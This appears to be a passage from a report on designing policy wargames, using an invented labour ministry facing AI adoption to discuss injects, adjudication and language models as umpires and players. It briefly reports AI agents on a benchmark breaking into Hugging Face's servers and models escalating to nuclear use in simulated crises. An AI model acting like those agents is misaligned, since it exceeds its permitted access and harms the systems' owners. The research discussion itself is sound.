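Compressing time does little harm when the skipped time is mostly waiting. Vykopal and colleagues note that an exercise lasting a few hours can cover a cyber incident lasting weeks. In labour policy, however, most of the work happens in the skipped time. Suppose a retraining scheme needs twelve months for legislation, then six for a budget, then nine to hire trainers and approve courses. A ministry that starts on the first day of the game will open the scheme after 27 months, three months into the second round. If the control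 team announces at year 2 that retraining is under way, the players will learn that they can wait for clear evidence before they act. That lesson is wrong on the fast arc, where 41 per cent of firms already use AI by year 2.

Delays before a measure takes effect also change the arc. On the ministry's slow arc, a subsidy after the first round brings adoption to 56 per cent by year 4 if it works immediately, but to only 45 per cent if it takes a year to reach firms. The control team can account for this by setting a lead time for every measure before the game and telling players what it is when they choose the measure.

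Gradual change is easy to miss between rounds. On the fast arc, adoption reaches 22 per cent after one year. A real ministry would see that figure and might revise its plans, but the players go straight from 10 to 41 per cent. A short bulletin halfway through the round gives them the chance to react. Players can also leave standing orders for the gap, such as extending unemployment benefits if unemployment passes 6 per cent. They are then less likely to complain that they would never have let things get so bad.

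Four years is also long enough for an election or a reshuffle, but the same person plays the minister all day. Governments in the game will therefore tend to follow their plans more consistently than real ones do. Organisers can test this by swapping two players between rounds and seeing which policies they keep.

Some events play out over weeks, too short a time to register in a two-year round, so they need a slower clock. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) warns that finding out why an AI system failed can take weeks, and recommends a plan for what to do with the system in the meantime. If AI payroll software fails in the ministry game, the control team could stop the main clock and spend half an hour on the first week, when officials have to decide, without knowing what is wrong, whether to switch off software that pays millions of people.

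### The last round

Players behave differently when they know the game is about to end. They may spend all their money, break agreements or take risks, because nobody will have time to punish them.

Suppose the employers have promised not to lay anyone off. If they break the promise, they gain 3 points immediately but lose 2 points in every later round because the ministry and unions retaliate. In the first of three rounds, they would lose 4 points later, so they keep the promise. In the second round, they would lose only 2, so they break it. A real employers' federation expects to deal with the ministry for decades, so it would lose far more by breaking a promise.

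One remedy is for the control team to roll a die after each round and stop on a one or a two, so that players can't predict the end. After any round, players can then expect two more on average, so a player who breaks the promise loses 4 points and gains 3. But about one such game in eleven would run past six rounds, and few officials can keep an afternoon free for a game with no fixed end. A more practical remedy is to tell players that the control team will describe the world two years after the last decision. In year 6, 49 per cent of firms use AI on the slow arc and 79 per cent on the fast one, so there is still plenty to describe.

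Organisers can also use the last round for backcasting, working backwards from a future situation to the steps that would have prevented it or prepared for it. The control team ends play at year 4, and the players leave their roles and choose something about that world that they would not want to leave to their successors, such as a retraining scheme that opened too late. They then ask what had to be ready by year 2, who had to prepare it, and when that person had to start. If the scheme takes 27 months to prepare, the ministry would have had to start three months before the game's starting date, so the real officials in the room are already late.

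Hindsight can distort backcasting because the players now know which arc they were on, so they should check each step against the other arc too. On the slow arc, 20,000 retraining places might be half empty in year 2, when only 19 per cent of firms use AI. Finding out which tasks firms use AI for would be cheap and useful on both arcs. A measure worth taking whichever scenario comes true is called a no-regret action.

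### What goes into an inject

An inject can be an email, a news report, a table of statistics or a person who walks into the room with a demand. Vykopal and colleagues point out that some injects only give players information they will need later, while others require them to produce something, such as a situation report for their managers.

Organisers keep their injects in a master scenario events list. The 2020 HSEEP guidance gives ten fields for each entry, filled in here for an event in the ministry exercise.

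| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Event number | 3 |
| Scenario time | Year 2, January |
| Event type | Inject |
| Inject mode | Email with a one-page statistical release |
| From | Statistics office, played by the control team |
| To | Labour ministry and trade unions |
| Message | Vacancies for junior office jobs have fallen by 25 per cent in a year |
| Expected response | The ministry asks which employers account for the fall |
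| Exercise objective | Find out what evidence officials need before they blame AI |
| Notes | Time of delivery, actual response, special instructions |

The forms that organisers use in practice often have more space to record what actually happened. EuFMD's *Scenario planning documents* (2020), from a European body that works on foot-and-mouth disease, include a completed form from an exercise on African horse sickness. A facilitator, acting for one country's chief veterinary officer, emails another country's chief veterinary officer to ask about disease-carrying insects near a horse event. The form has an instruction that an entomologist should prepare the answer, with an empty box below it for the observed action. Massachusetts has a similar *Master Scenario Events List (MSEL) Inject Form* with spaces for the expected and actual times.

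The American guidance recognises three kinds of event, which *HSEEP Volume II* calls contextual injects, expected action events and contingency injects. The edition that the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) released in February 2020 calls the first kind "inject" and keeps the other two names almost unchanged.

Contextual injects build the fictional world and give players something to respond to. The 2007 edition describes an exercise on information sharing in which an actor tells a police officer that someone nearby is behaving suspiciously. In the ministry exercise, the fall in vacancies is a contextual inject.

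An expected action is a timetable entry that marks when the players should do something themselves, such as setting up decontamination after a chemical attack. Nobody delivers it to them, but the control team watches for it and notes when it happens. If players act earlier than the organisers expected, both editions tell controllers to write down the time and let play continue.

Organisers hold a contingency inject in reserve in case players miss something. In the 2007 example, responders fail to find a second explosive device at the scene of an attack, so an actor reports seeing suspicious activity near it. The responders then find the device, and the organisers can still test what they do next.

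In both editions, the events list is mainly for operations-based exercises, in which people carry out a response in real time or close to it. These are drills, functional exercises (which usually simulate the movement of people and equipment) and full-scale exercises. The guidance classes tabletop exercises and games as discussion-based, and their documents are a situation manual and a facilitator guide instead. In practice, some tabletop exercises also use an events list, such as O'Reilly's *Sample Zero Trust Master Scenario Events List*, which is for a cybersecurity tabletop.

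Policy wargamers who borrow the list should be careful with the "expected response" field. Fire crews have a written procedure for a chemical spill, and an exercise tests whether they follow it. A labour ministry has no such procedure for when 41 per cent of firms use AI, so the expected response is only the organisers' guess. A contingency inject that steers players back towards that guess would remove the behaviour the organisers wanted to observe. It is better to fill in the field before the game, keep it from the players, and treat every departure from it as a possible finding.

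Many American officials will already know this format. According to a June notice in the Federal Register (2026), FEMA wants to keep using its standard forms for exercise reports, preparedness plans and requests for support, some of which it requires as a condition of its grants. It expects state, local and tribal governments to submit 471 responses a year, each taking about 31 hours.

### When to release an inject

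The simplest trigger is the clock. The vacancy figures arrive ten minutes into the round at year 2, whatever the players are doing. Every group gets the same event at the same point, which makes groups easier to compare. But one group may have spent those ten minutes on this problem while another is still reading the briefing.

A conditional inject depends on what the players do. The INJECT platform uses milestones, which are statements about a team's progress that are either true or false, such as "the team has reported the breach". When a milestone becomes true, the platform can send the next inject, so each team moves at its own pace. Vykopal and colleagues found this the hardest part for designers to learn. They tend to write a story in which one event leads to the next and forget to plan for a team that doesn't do the obvious thing. The milestone then stays false, no inject arrives,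 and the exercise stalls.

A time limit prevents this. In the ministry exercise, the unions could threaten a strike as soon as the ministry rejects a retraining scheme, or at minute 40 if it has made no decision by then. Hays and White describe a less visible version of the problem, in which a team never runs the network scan that would have revealed the attacker's second way in, so play continues with that part of the scenario unused. This is a useful lesson about the team's procedures in a training exercise, but in a policy wargame it may only mean that the designers made the interesting question too hard to find.

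Players can also draw injects at random, as in HAIWIRE, an exercise on AI incidents from IQT, an American investor that works with the intelligence agencies. They draw an incident and then a series of injects, and have to respond to each one. In Hogan and Brennen's published sample game, the players manage a technology company whose chess robot has fractured its seven-year-old opponent's finger. The first inject reveals that employees are furious because most learned about the accident online or from people outside the company. Hogan and Brennen say a small group needs at least 20 minutes for a full game, while Brennen describes a 60-minute session.

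Random draws stop the organisers from steering the story, since they don't know what is coming either. The injects, such as the one about angry employees, have to be general enough to follow almost any incident. Random draws suit practice in handling AI failures, but an adoption game needs events that match the level of adoption. They also make groups hard to compare. With ten inject cards and three draws, there are 720 possible sequences, so two groups will rarely play the same one.

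A deck in which half the incident cards were attacks would mislead players about what usually goes wrong. Brennen reports that 95 per cent of 169 publicly reported AI incidents between 1988 and 2021 involved no attacker. The share of attacks may have risen since then.

Finally, the control team can release injects when it thinks the moment is right. In the American guidance, the person who manages the events list decides whether players need a contingency inject. This is the most flexible method, and a good facilitator can use it to rescue a dull or confused session. It is also the easiest to abuse, often without anyone noticing. If the control team adds pressure whenever players choose a policy it finds naive, that policy will look worse than it is. The team should therefore write down its reason for each inject at the time of release, before anyone knows the outcome.

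### Six injects for the labour ministry

The table shows a short events list for the ministry exercise. The adoption figures apply only if players have not yet changed the arc. If they have, the control team replaces the figure before sending the inject.

| No. and year | Firms using AI (slow / fast arc) | Inject | Sender | Recipient | Decision forced | What the note-taker records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
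| 1, year 0 | 10% / 10% | An insurer will stop hiring claims clerks and use AI instead | Insurer's chief executive | Labour ministry | Whether to make firms report hiring freezes linked to AI | Data the ministry asks for; employers' objections |
| 2, year 0 | 10% / 10% | The budget can pay for an adoption subsidy, 20,000 retraining places or something else at the same cost | Finance ministry | Labour ministry | How to spend the money | The choice, the reasons, and the adoption level each team expects in year 2 |
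| 3, year 2 | 19% / 41% | Vacancies for junior office jobs have fallen by 25 per cent in a year | Statistics office | Labour ministry and unions | Whether to respond as if AI were the cause | The cause each team names and the evidence it requests |
| 4, year 2 | 19% / 41% | AI payroll software has underpaid 60,000 workers, and nobody knows why | National newspaper | All teams | Whether to make firms liable for AI errors | Steps taken before anyone knows the cause; who pays |
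| 5, year 2 (contingency) | 19% / 41% | A town that depends on call centres asks for help | Town's mayor | Labour ministry | Whether to target help by region or by occupation | Whether any team had already raised regional job losses |
| 6, year 4 | 33% / 71% | Unemployment is the same as in year 0, so the retraining scheme should close | Finance ministry | Labour ministry | Whether to keep, shrink or close the scheme | The decision, and the adoption level each team expects in year 6 |

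The same message can call for different decisions on the two arcs. If junior office vacancies are spread evenly across firms, AI can't explain the whole 25 per cent fall in vacancies on the slow arc, because they would drop by only 19 per cent even if every firm using AI stopped advertising them. On the fast arc, AI could explain it if those firms had cut their vacancies by about 60 per cent. A careful ministry on the slow arc would look for another cause, such as a recession. It would also ask for a breakdown by employer size, since large firms may adopt AI earlier and advertise more jobs.

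The payroll failure makes the liability rule matter more. The rule halves the ceiling on adoption to 40 per cent. On the slow arc, this lowers adoption in year 4 by only six percentage points. On the fast arc, adoption is already at 41 per cent, so some firms would have to give up AI, and adoption in year 4 would be 40 per cent instead of 71. Players on the slow arc may see liability as a modest protection for workers, while employers on the fast arc will oppose it as a ban on further growth.

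At the final inject, the situation is calmer on the fast arc because adoption has already reached 71 per cent and can rise by only another nine points. If unemployment hasn't moved, the finance ministry has a reasonable case for closing the scheme. Closing it is riskier on the slow arc, where adoption is about to rise from 33 to 49 per cent in two years and reopening the scheme could take another 27 months. Anyone who reads only the unemployment figures would see an equally good case for closing it on either arc.

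### How injects go wrong

Some injects contain their own answer. If the statistics office reports that AI has destroyed thousands of clerical jobs and that experts recommend retraining, nearly every team will choose retraining, and the organisers won't learn what the teams would have chosen without the suggestion. The second inject in the table comes close to doing this because it names two policies. The words "something else at the same cost" help a little, but most teams will still pick one of the two. Organisers can quickly test a draft by showing it to a few colleagues who won't be playing. If they all write down the same decision within a minute, the inject needs rewriting.

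Too many injects produce shallow decisions. Six injects in a 25-minute discussion leave about four minutes for each, which is enough time to react but not to work out a policy. The ministry exercise therefore spreads its six over three rounds. Organisers can reasonably use many injects to see what officials ignore when they can't deal with everything, but then they should not treat the hurried answers as considered judgments. Vykopal and colleagues found that a run of similar injects could wear trainees out even if it looked varied in a planning diagram.

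Other injects contradict what the players have already done. Suppose the ministry requires firms to report hiring freezes in year 0, and then an inject in year 2 has a newspaper complain that nobody collects those figures. Players quickly conclude that their decisions don't matter, and some stop taking them seriously. The American guidance includes a "ground truth advisor" who keeps the details of the scenario consistent. In a policy wargame, this person also needs a running list of the players' decisions and has to check every remaining inject against it. The sixth inject makes no sense if the ministry never opened a retraining scheme, so the control team needs another version ready.

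Constant escalation is the most misleading failure. Organisers want to keep busy people interested, so they make each event worse than the last, moving from a hiring freeze to a strike to a banking crisis. Players learn that moderate measures never work and turn to emergency powers. The after-action report may then conclude that officials overreact to AI, even though the events were scheduled to get worse whatever the players did. To avoid this, designers can write a quiet version of each round in advance and use it whenever the players' decisions would plausibly have prevented the trouble. Participants may be disappointed by a dull game in which 71 per cent of firms use AI and unemployment stays the same, but that result would still be worth reporting.

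### What exercise platforms have measured

Software can record much of this automatically. INJECT logs the emails each team sends, the tools it uses, and when it reaches each milestone. It also groups teams that progressed in similar ways and shows where a team left the path the designers had planned. The organizers of a policy wargame could use the same kinds of records to see how long each committee waited before asking for better data on AI use.

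There is still little evidence on whether such platforms improve exercises. Between October 2024 and March 2026, Vykopal and colleagues ran 25 exercises on problems such as phishing, lost phones and data breaches. The exercises had 743 trainees, most of them undergraduates. Four of the exercises each had between 109 and 113 cybersecurity students over two years of a course, so the total probably counts many people more than once. Thirteen of the 25 exercises, with 209 trainees in total, had no instructor.

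Vykopal and colleagues report more engagement, better collaboration and faster feedback than with traditional teaching. They draw their 24 lessons from questionnaires that trainees completed after the exercises and from focus groups with eight instructors. They had no control group, so the improvements are best read as the opinion of experienced teachers. The practical problems are more convincing, because organisers rarely advertise what went wrong. For instance, when several teams simultaneously reached a milestone that an instructor had to assess, some had to wait while others moved ahead.

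The platform's most useful feature for policy research may be that it can run the same scenario for up to 100 teams in parallel. If 60 of 100 teams chose a subsidy, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the underlying rate would be about 50 to 70 per cent. If four of six committees chose it, the interval would be about 22 to 96 per cent, which is too wide to provide much information. But student teams can't stand in for cabinets. Exercises that run without an instructor also have to rely on answers that software can mark, such as multiple-choice answers, so a team with an unexpected policy would have no way to enter it.

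Trainees consistently wanted more time for the discussion afterwards, when they could compare their decisions with those of other teams and ask whether their choices would work in reality. Vykopal and colleagues think most of the learning happens in that discussion. They also cite earlier work in which 90 decision-makers took part in 20- to 70-minute ransomware exercises and found them valuable but too short. If the labour ministry's exercise falls behind schedule, the control team would do better to drop an inject than to shorten the closing discussion.

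## How moves are turned into outcomes, by people and by language models

On the fast arc of the invented ministry exercise, 41 per cent of firms use AI in year 2. Suppose the ministry then passes a rule that makes firms consult their staff before they give a new task to AI. Someone has to decide how much difference the rule makes before play can move on to year 4.

The control team's economist thinks about the effect of consultation for a few minutes and cuts the growth rate, r, from 1.0 to 0.7. Adoption then reaches 65 per cent in year 4 instead of 71. The organisers write in their after-action report that consultation slows adoption only slightly, and a minister who reads this may drop the idea. But the exercise did not test how consultation affects adoption, because the six-point difference was calculated from the economist's guess of 0.7. A different guess would have produced a different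 finding, even if the players had made the same decisions.

| Ruling on the consultation rule | Firms using AI in year 4 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| No effect (r stays at 1.0) | 71% | – |
| r falls to 0.9 | 69% | 2 points |
| r falls to 0.7 | 65% | 6 points |
| r falls to 0.4 | 56% | 15 points |
| r stays at 1.0, but the ceiling falls from 80% to 60% | 56% | 14 points |

A rule that affects only r delays adoption, which still ends up near 80 per cent. By year 6, the gap between the 1.0 and 0.7 rulings has shrunk to three points. A rule that lowers the ceiling reduces adoption permanently. The economist was therefore choosing between a delay and a permanent limit, though probably without thinking of the ruling that way.

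Even "slightly" is debatable. With r at 0.7, adoption reaches 71 per cent about ten months later than it would without the rule, a delay that could matter a good deal to a ministry whose retraining scheme takes 27 months to open.

The exercise did produce evidence about the players, such as why the ministry preferred consultation to a subsidy and what the employers offered to have the rule dropped. Stephen Downes-Martin, who chaired a working group on the validity of wargames, thinks organisers make two basic mistakes (cited in Epstein, 2026, *Thumb on the scale*). They treat adjudicators as impartial when the adjudicators are the dominant players, and they treat the players' decisions as the main result when the reasoning behind them is worth more.

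### Rules, judgement, argued odds and open discussion

Rigid adjudication follows rules that the designers wrote before play. Early Kriegsspiel worked this way, using tables and dice to settle what a cannon did to a line of infantry. In the ministry exercise, the designers could write a table in which consultation multiplies r by 0.7. Every group that passes the rule then gets the same effect, so if two groups on the same arc finish at different levels of adoption, the difference must come from their choices. Outside economists can also read the table and object to it before anyone plays. However, the table reflects the designers' theory of the world and covers only the moves they thought of. It would have no row, for example, for a team that wants to pay firms for each trainee they hire.

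By the 1870s, many umpires had abandoned the tables as too slow and ruled from experience instead. This is free adjudication, the method used by the economist who chose 0.7. It can handle any move a player invents, which is why Avin and colleagues relied on a facilitator's judgement in their early role-plays. But a second economist might have chosen 0.9, and the first might have chosen 0.5 on another day. Adjudicators often don't write down the theory of the world behind their rulings. The method also depends on finding a skilled adjudicator. *Back to the Basics in Wargaming*, a War Room article from the US Army War College, quotes an old complaint about free Kriegsspiel that "there is no one here who understands how to conduct it rightly".

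Many organisers compromise by using semi-rigid adjudication, in which the rules give a result and the lead adjudicator can change it. This works well if the adjudicator records a reason for each change, so that other people have more than a number to check. For example, if the adjudicator writes "Consultation cuts r to 0.7 because most firms will treat it as a form to fill in", somebody could check that reason by asking firms.

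In a matrix game, a player proposes an action and gives reasons why it would succeed, the others give reasons why it would fail, and the group or an umpire turns the argument into odds. A die roll then determines the outcome. In the exercise that Epstein studied, a player who claims a 60 per cent chance of success has to roll at least 9 on a 20-sided die. Each argument in favour adds one to the roll and each argument against subtracts one, up to a total of three either way. If the ministry claims 60 per cent for the consultation rule and has two more arguments than its opponents, it needs to roll only 7 or more, so its chance rises to 70 per cent.

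The same procedure can produce different outcomes. If success lowers r to 0.7 and failure leaves it at 1.0, two groups can pass the same rule for the same reasons and finish at 65 and 71 per cent because of a die roll. Someone also had to choose the value of 0.7. The odds depend on what the players believe and how many arguments they can think of. In Epstein's data, players gave their own actions a 58.5 per cent chance of success on average, and the rules raised this to 74.3 per cent. Since the basic conversion returns the player's own odds, the bonuses for arguments and resources must account for nearly all of the increase. A ministry that offers many arguments would therefore find it easier to carry out policy in the game than in reality.

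The wargame designer Tom Mouat recommends a version that makes more use of disagreement. Everyone writes down odds independently and reveals them together, and groups of under about twenty use the median. Suppose seven people rate the consultation rule's chances at 20, 30, 40, 60, 60, 70 and 90 per cent. The median is 60, but the spread from 20 to 90 should interest a policy team more. If the employers gave the low figures and the unions the high ones, they disagree about what consultation would mean in practice, and the ministry can investigate that after the game.

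Finally, organisers can let players discuss a situation without giving their decisions any consequences. Adoption in year 4 is 71 per cent whatever the ministry does, much as the second turn in RAND's AGI exercises is the same for every group. This is the most repeatable format, and the control team doesn't have to invent the effects of a policy. But it still implies that nothing a labour ministry does in two years makes any difference. Players who don't know that the designers fixed the future to allow comparison may conclude that their policy failed.

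Under any of these methods except open discussion, organisers also have to decide whether to rule in private or in front of the players. Private rulings are faster, but open ones suit exercises where the players know more than the control team. A human-resources director, for example, can explain what firms actually do when a law requires them to consult. But the director may also be playing the employers' federation, and so have a reason to exaggerate the harm consultation would do.

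### How steady is a referee?

Epstein used language models to measure how much outcomes depend on the adjudicator. The test used 378 player actions from nine games about an incident in July 2026, in which AI agents working on an OpenAI benchmark broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The players followed a script and every die roll stayed the same, so only the ruling could turn a success into a failure. Anthropic's Opus 5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro each judged the actions under two methods, one that let the model adjust the number from the rulebook and one in which it set the number itself.

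Epstein then ran the same models again on the same actions. Between runs, 3 to 6 per cent of outcomes changed when the models adjusted the rulebook's number, and 14 to 16 per cent changed when they set the number themselves. Switching to the other model changed only about three percentage points more of the outcomes than rerunning the same one, and with nine games even that gap is uncertain. Organisers therefore have at least as much reason to consider how much freedom to give a model as which model to use. Epstein also found that, when told to start from the rulebook and adjust where the argument justified it, Gemini kept the rulebook's difficulty 93 per cent of the time and Opus 16 per cent.

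A panel of four models reversed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, but the total number of successes rose by only eight because the changes went in both directions. The panel and the rulebook would look nearly equivalent to anyone who checked only the success rate.

Whether the choice of adjudicator matters depends on how many rulings support a conclusion. One published finding, that players would adopt a condition on releasing future AI agents, rested on 190 rulings. It appeared in all nine games under every adjudicator, except in one repeat run, where it appeared in eight. Another finding, that the next generation of agents would resume its predecessors' work, rested on 15 rulings and appeared in six to nine games, depending on the adjudicator. Epstein suggests counting the rulings behind a finding before arguing about the quality of the adjudicator. In the ministry exercise, the finding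 that consultation has a weak effect rests on a single ruling.

The models were poor at signalling doubt. Panel members could answer "not sure", but none did in 1,511 rulings. Wide disagreement within the panel didn't identify the fragile rulings either.

The test measures consistency rather than accuracy. A table that always gives 0.7 is perfectly consistent, even if 0.7 is wrong every time. Nobody asked human umpires to judge the same actions twice, so it is unknown whether people are more or less consistent than the models.

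### Models as assistants to human umpires

The US Army War College used language models for a narrower task. In the 2025–26 academic year, a few of its seminars played Pacific Strategy, a three-day game about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The first day covers a six-month crisis, the second covers two months of operations in two turns, and the third covers 72 hours of fighting. Each team writes a plan, usually five to ten pages long. The instructors discuss the main results, then upload both plans to a language model, which looks for points where the plans collide and recommends an outcome.

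When the plans led to large battles, the instructors decided who won and the model estimated the losses. For one landing in southern Taiwan, it put the losses of two amphibious brigades at about 70 per cent of their strength. It also wrote the intelligence reports that opened the next turn, which served as injects. Instructors had to correct details the model had invented, and they sometimes changed outcomes to make students face a problem that the course required. One instructor could brief the students on the main results immediately, and a detailed report followed 30 to 60 minutes later.

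The instructors deliberately gave the model no criteria for judging the plans, so it chose three: the balance of risk and decisiveness, the coordination of different kinds of forces, and the use of allies. War Room notes that these largely match the college's curriculum. Some match is to be expected, because the instructors had loaded the course material into the model and told it to give that material priority. A student may therefore do well just by writing in the language of the course. That is acceptable in a classroom, where the purpose is to learn the course, but it would be a problem for anyone using the game to test whether the curriculum is right about war.

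War Room calls the results universally positive, which is the judgement of the staff who ran the trial. The motive is practical, since the college wants a game that 400 students in 24 seminars can play, and it doesn't have 24 expert umpiring teams.

*From Strategy to Code* (2025), from NATO's Joint Warfare Centre in Norway, describes Frontlines of Rasputitsa, a three-phase experiment on 28 November 2025. First, AI played an entire wargame without people. It told a coherent story but made serious procedural errors. Next, people played with AI as a helper, and it explained the rules better than it applied them. In the last phase, the centre gave the AI its rules in a structured format, and both its compliance and the clarity of its rulings improved significantly. The centre gives no error rates, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

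A coherent story makes errors in applying the rules harder to notice. For example, a model might report that employers have begun consulting their staff, two unions have called off a strike and adoption has reached 52 per cent. This sounds plausible, but the formula gives 65 per cent. Epstein recommends using a fixed ledger for everything that software can calculate and letting the model judge only the rest. In the ministry exercise, a spreadsheet would then calculate the adoption figure and the model would write the newspaper article about it.

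### Models at the table

Snow Globe, the software behind Hogan and Brennen's wargames, can use language models in almost every role. The models can play allies or opponents, advise human players, write injects in response to the players' decisions, and adjudicate. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) describes a joint CIA and IQT project that used the software to study how intelligence officers might work with AI.

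The first full game, in April 2025, had six players, who worked on a fictional geopolitical crisis with AI assistants. Each player chose from six personalities, including a pacifist, an aggressor, a tactician and a strategist. Players used the assistants to find facts, compare options and draft recommendations. They rated the experience 4.25 out of 5 on average, and three-quarters said the assistant had suggested a course of action they hadn't considered. Three-quarters of six isn't a whole number, so it seems only four players answered.

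Everyone who answered agreed that the assistant "seemed accurate", but this is better evidence of their trust than of its accuracy. Only one player, the most experienced with AI, asked an assistant for its sources and reasoning. Policy teams that use such assistants should expect equally little checking, and a note-taker could record which of the assistant's claims people check.

Brennan and colleagues regard hallucination, a model's tendency to produce plausible falsehoods, as an advantage in a wargame, because their software could describe the diplomacy of countries with invented names from very little background. That is a fair point about invented countries, but the players in the labour ministry, which is also invented, are real officials who know employment law. A model that makes up a statute will either mislead them or lose their confidence.

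*Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a game held in November 2025 at George Mason University, near Washington, in which 15 defence attachés and senior officers from 12 NATO countries faced a Russia played by ChatGPT. In the scenario, a Russian drilling platform with a naval escort had anchored in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard. Over five turns, representing about a day, the allies tried to agree on a response, with 30 minutes for each discussion. If they couldn't agree, the alliance did nothing that turn, though individual countries could still act.

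ChatGPT was an effective opponent in some respects. When Norway tried to board the platform, ChatGPT sent armed coast guard vessels, protested at the United Nations, banned exports of Arctic crude oil and staged video footage that presented the boarding as aggression. The allies then split between those who wanted to press on and those who feared losing the argument in public. A good human player in that role would have aimed for roughly the same result.

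It also claimed a "Scientific Safety Zone" under a 1974 maritime convention, but the Latvian attaché pointed out that the convention doesn't provide for one. In another turn it offered Poland better terms on Russian liquefied natural gas, which Poland doesn't buy. A gamemaster who was checking the moves for obvious errors let both through. A false legal claim might be a realistic Russian tactic, but the players couldn't tell whether Russia was bluffing or the software had made a mistake.

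The four Russia specialists who reviewed the game found its Russia too rational, because it never made a nuclear threat or did anything disproportionate. Wolfe attributes this partly to the prompt, which penalised escalation and specified how much weight to give each Russian institution but did not describe any leader's temper or fear of humiliation. Players also felt the pressure rose at a steady rate whatever they did. Because no human team played Russia in a parallel game, Wolfe's evidence is expert opinion about plausibility, and Wolfe accepts that such behaviour is hard to validate.

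### What cheap repetition buys

*It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, makes the general case for using language models in wargames. An analytical wargame typically costs between hundreds of thousands and millions of dollars. Senior officials rarely have a free day, and players with ties to the Chinese or Russian government are even harder to find. Models can play those roles. Designers can also use them to generate many starting situations instead of one, which matters because teams often pick the most frightening scenario and every game then leads to war. If designers keep records of the prompts and data, others can repeat the work.

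*Shall We Play a Game?* (Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) reviews 100 studies of AI in wargames and argues that language models are rapidly approaching expert ability in strategic planning and will one day surpass it. The NATO experiment, the Snow Globe game and the Arctic game were all in 2025, and the Arctic game used a model that was already old. Better models should make fewer mistakes about gas exports.

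A better model won't by itself solve the problem of the economist's 0.7. If the control team has models play the ministry exercise 1,000 times on the fast arc, with the same table of effects, adoption in year 4 will be 65 per cent in every run where the ministry passes the consultation rule in year 2 and nothing else changes the arc. The runs show how often a model playing the ministry chooses consultation, but not whether consultation works. Asking the model for r 1,000 times doesn't help either, because if it answers 0.7 nearly every time, the team still has only one opinion. An essay in War on the Rocks, an online magazine on defence, argues more broadly that algorithmic adjudication does not necessarily make a game more rigorous.

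Repetition is useful when the assumptions vary. The team could set r after consultation at a different value between 0.4 and 0.9 in each run. Adoption in year 4 would range from 56 to 69 per cent, and the team could look for decisions that change within that range. If the players close the retraining scheme at 69 per cent but keep it open at 56, the effect of consultation is worth researching properly. If they keep it open across the whole range, the economist's guess made little difference to that decision.

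### Why do model-played games escalate?

The longest-running dispute about language models as players is about nuclear war. In 2024, Stanford HAI, an AI institute, summarised an early experiment in which five models ran countries in a simulated conflict. All five escalated to some degree, in some cases as far as nuclear weapons, and it was hard to predict when they would escalate.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 crises. Each turn, both sides chose simultaneously from 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear attack. Each side announced an intention and took an action, and the two didn't have to match. According to King's College London's *Shall we play a game*, the models never used the eight options that involved giving ground.

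The meaning of this study's headline figure has already changed in retelling. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) reports tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of simulations. King's College London, Payne's university, describes the 95 per cent as nuclear signalling, or threats, in *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026). Anyone citing the figure should specify whether they mean threats or actual use.

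League and Dawson expected to see similar escalation in their own game, in which AI players ran two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, with an old border dispute. The states avoided war, and avoided it again in a second version that gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons. In a third version, League and Dawson told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

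League and Dawson suggest that escalation comes from the objectives in the game rather than from the model's disposition. This challenges an explanation they quote from Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, that the texts used to train models contain far more about coercion and deterrence than about backing down. League and Dawson say that a few runs of three versions can't settle the question. Their game also differed from Payne's in at least two ways. Players had no set goals at first, and they could write any move instead of choosing from a menu.

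The other studies give each explanation some support. In Payne's games, the same models behaved very differently when the scenario had a deadline, which looks like an effect of the game. GPT-5.2's win rate rose from zero in open-ended games to 75 per cent in those with a deadline, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 100 to 33 per cent. In the Arctic exercise, where the prompt penalised escalation, ChatGPT made no nuclear threats. But Stanford HAI reports that the most escalatory of the five early models was the only one without training based on human feedback. All five faced the same game, so its design alone can't explain that difference, although the models may have differed in other ways.

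The next step is to have one model play four versions of the same crisis, with and without an explicit objective, and with moves either chosen from a menu or left open. If nuclear use depends on the objective in both formats, that would strongly support League and Dawson's explanation. Repeating the four games with differently trained models would test Panda and Reddie's explanation.

Some newer studies isolate causes in this way. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gives nine models the same nine-round history, asks for a decision only in the tenth round, and varies only the language of the prompt. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) uses repeated runs with the answers in random order, so that a tendency to pick the first option isn't mistaken for a preference for war.

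Designers of economic games face a milder form of the same problem. A model playing the employers' federation may lay off far more people if told to maximise members' profits than if told to represent members' interests. Until someone has tried both instructions, a finding that employers respond to AI with mass layoffs may only reflect the wording of the prompt.

### Grudges, forgetfulness and other human habits

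Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, doubts that a language model will ever play a matrix game as an expert does. Professional games exist mainly to study how people decide, and people bring quirks such as a grudge against the facilitator or a liking for another player. They also forget things, in patterns nobody knows well enough to imitate. Cohen thinks a model's extra knowledge makes it a worse stand-in, since even a well-informed official knows much less. Cohen also doubits that a model would keep a secret or stick to the rules, citing the Hugging Face break-in.

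Designers have tried to address some of these problems. Payne's models had a memory in which old events faded but major betrayals did not, roughly imitating how people forget and hold grudges. Wolfe proposes giving a model a leader's profile, with triggers such as humiliation that make it take greater risks. Brennan and colleagues found that personalities can change the course of a game. But in their trial with a small model, assistants built around individual players' preferences behaved surprisingly alike, and the model tended to favour negotiation even when this didn't fit its assigned personality.

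These replies don't fully answer Cohen's objection. When a designer writes a grudge into a prompt, it reflects the designer's theory of how grudges work. That theory may be good, but the game can't reveal anything about grudges that the designer didn't already believe. A real official can surprise everyone by refusing a sensible compromise because of something that happened in the morning session.

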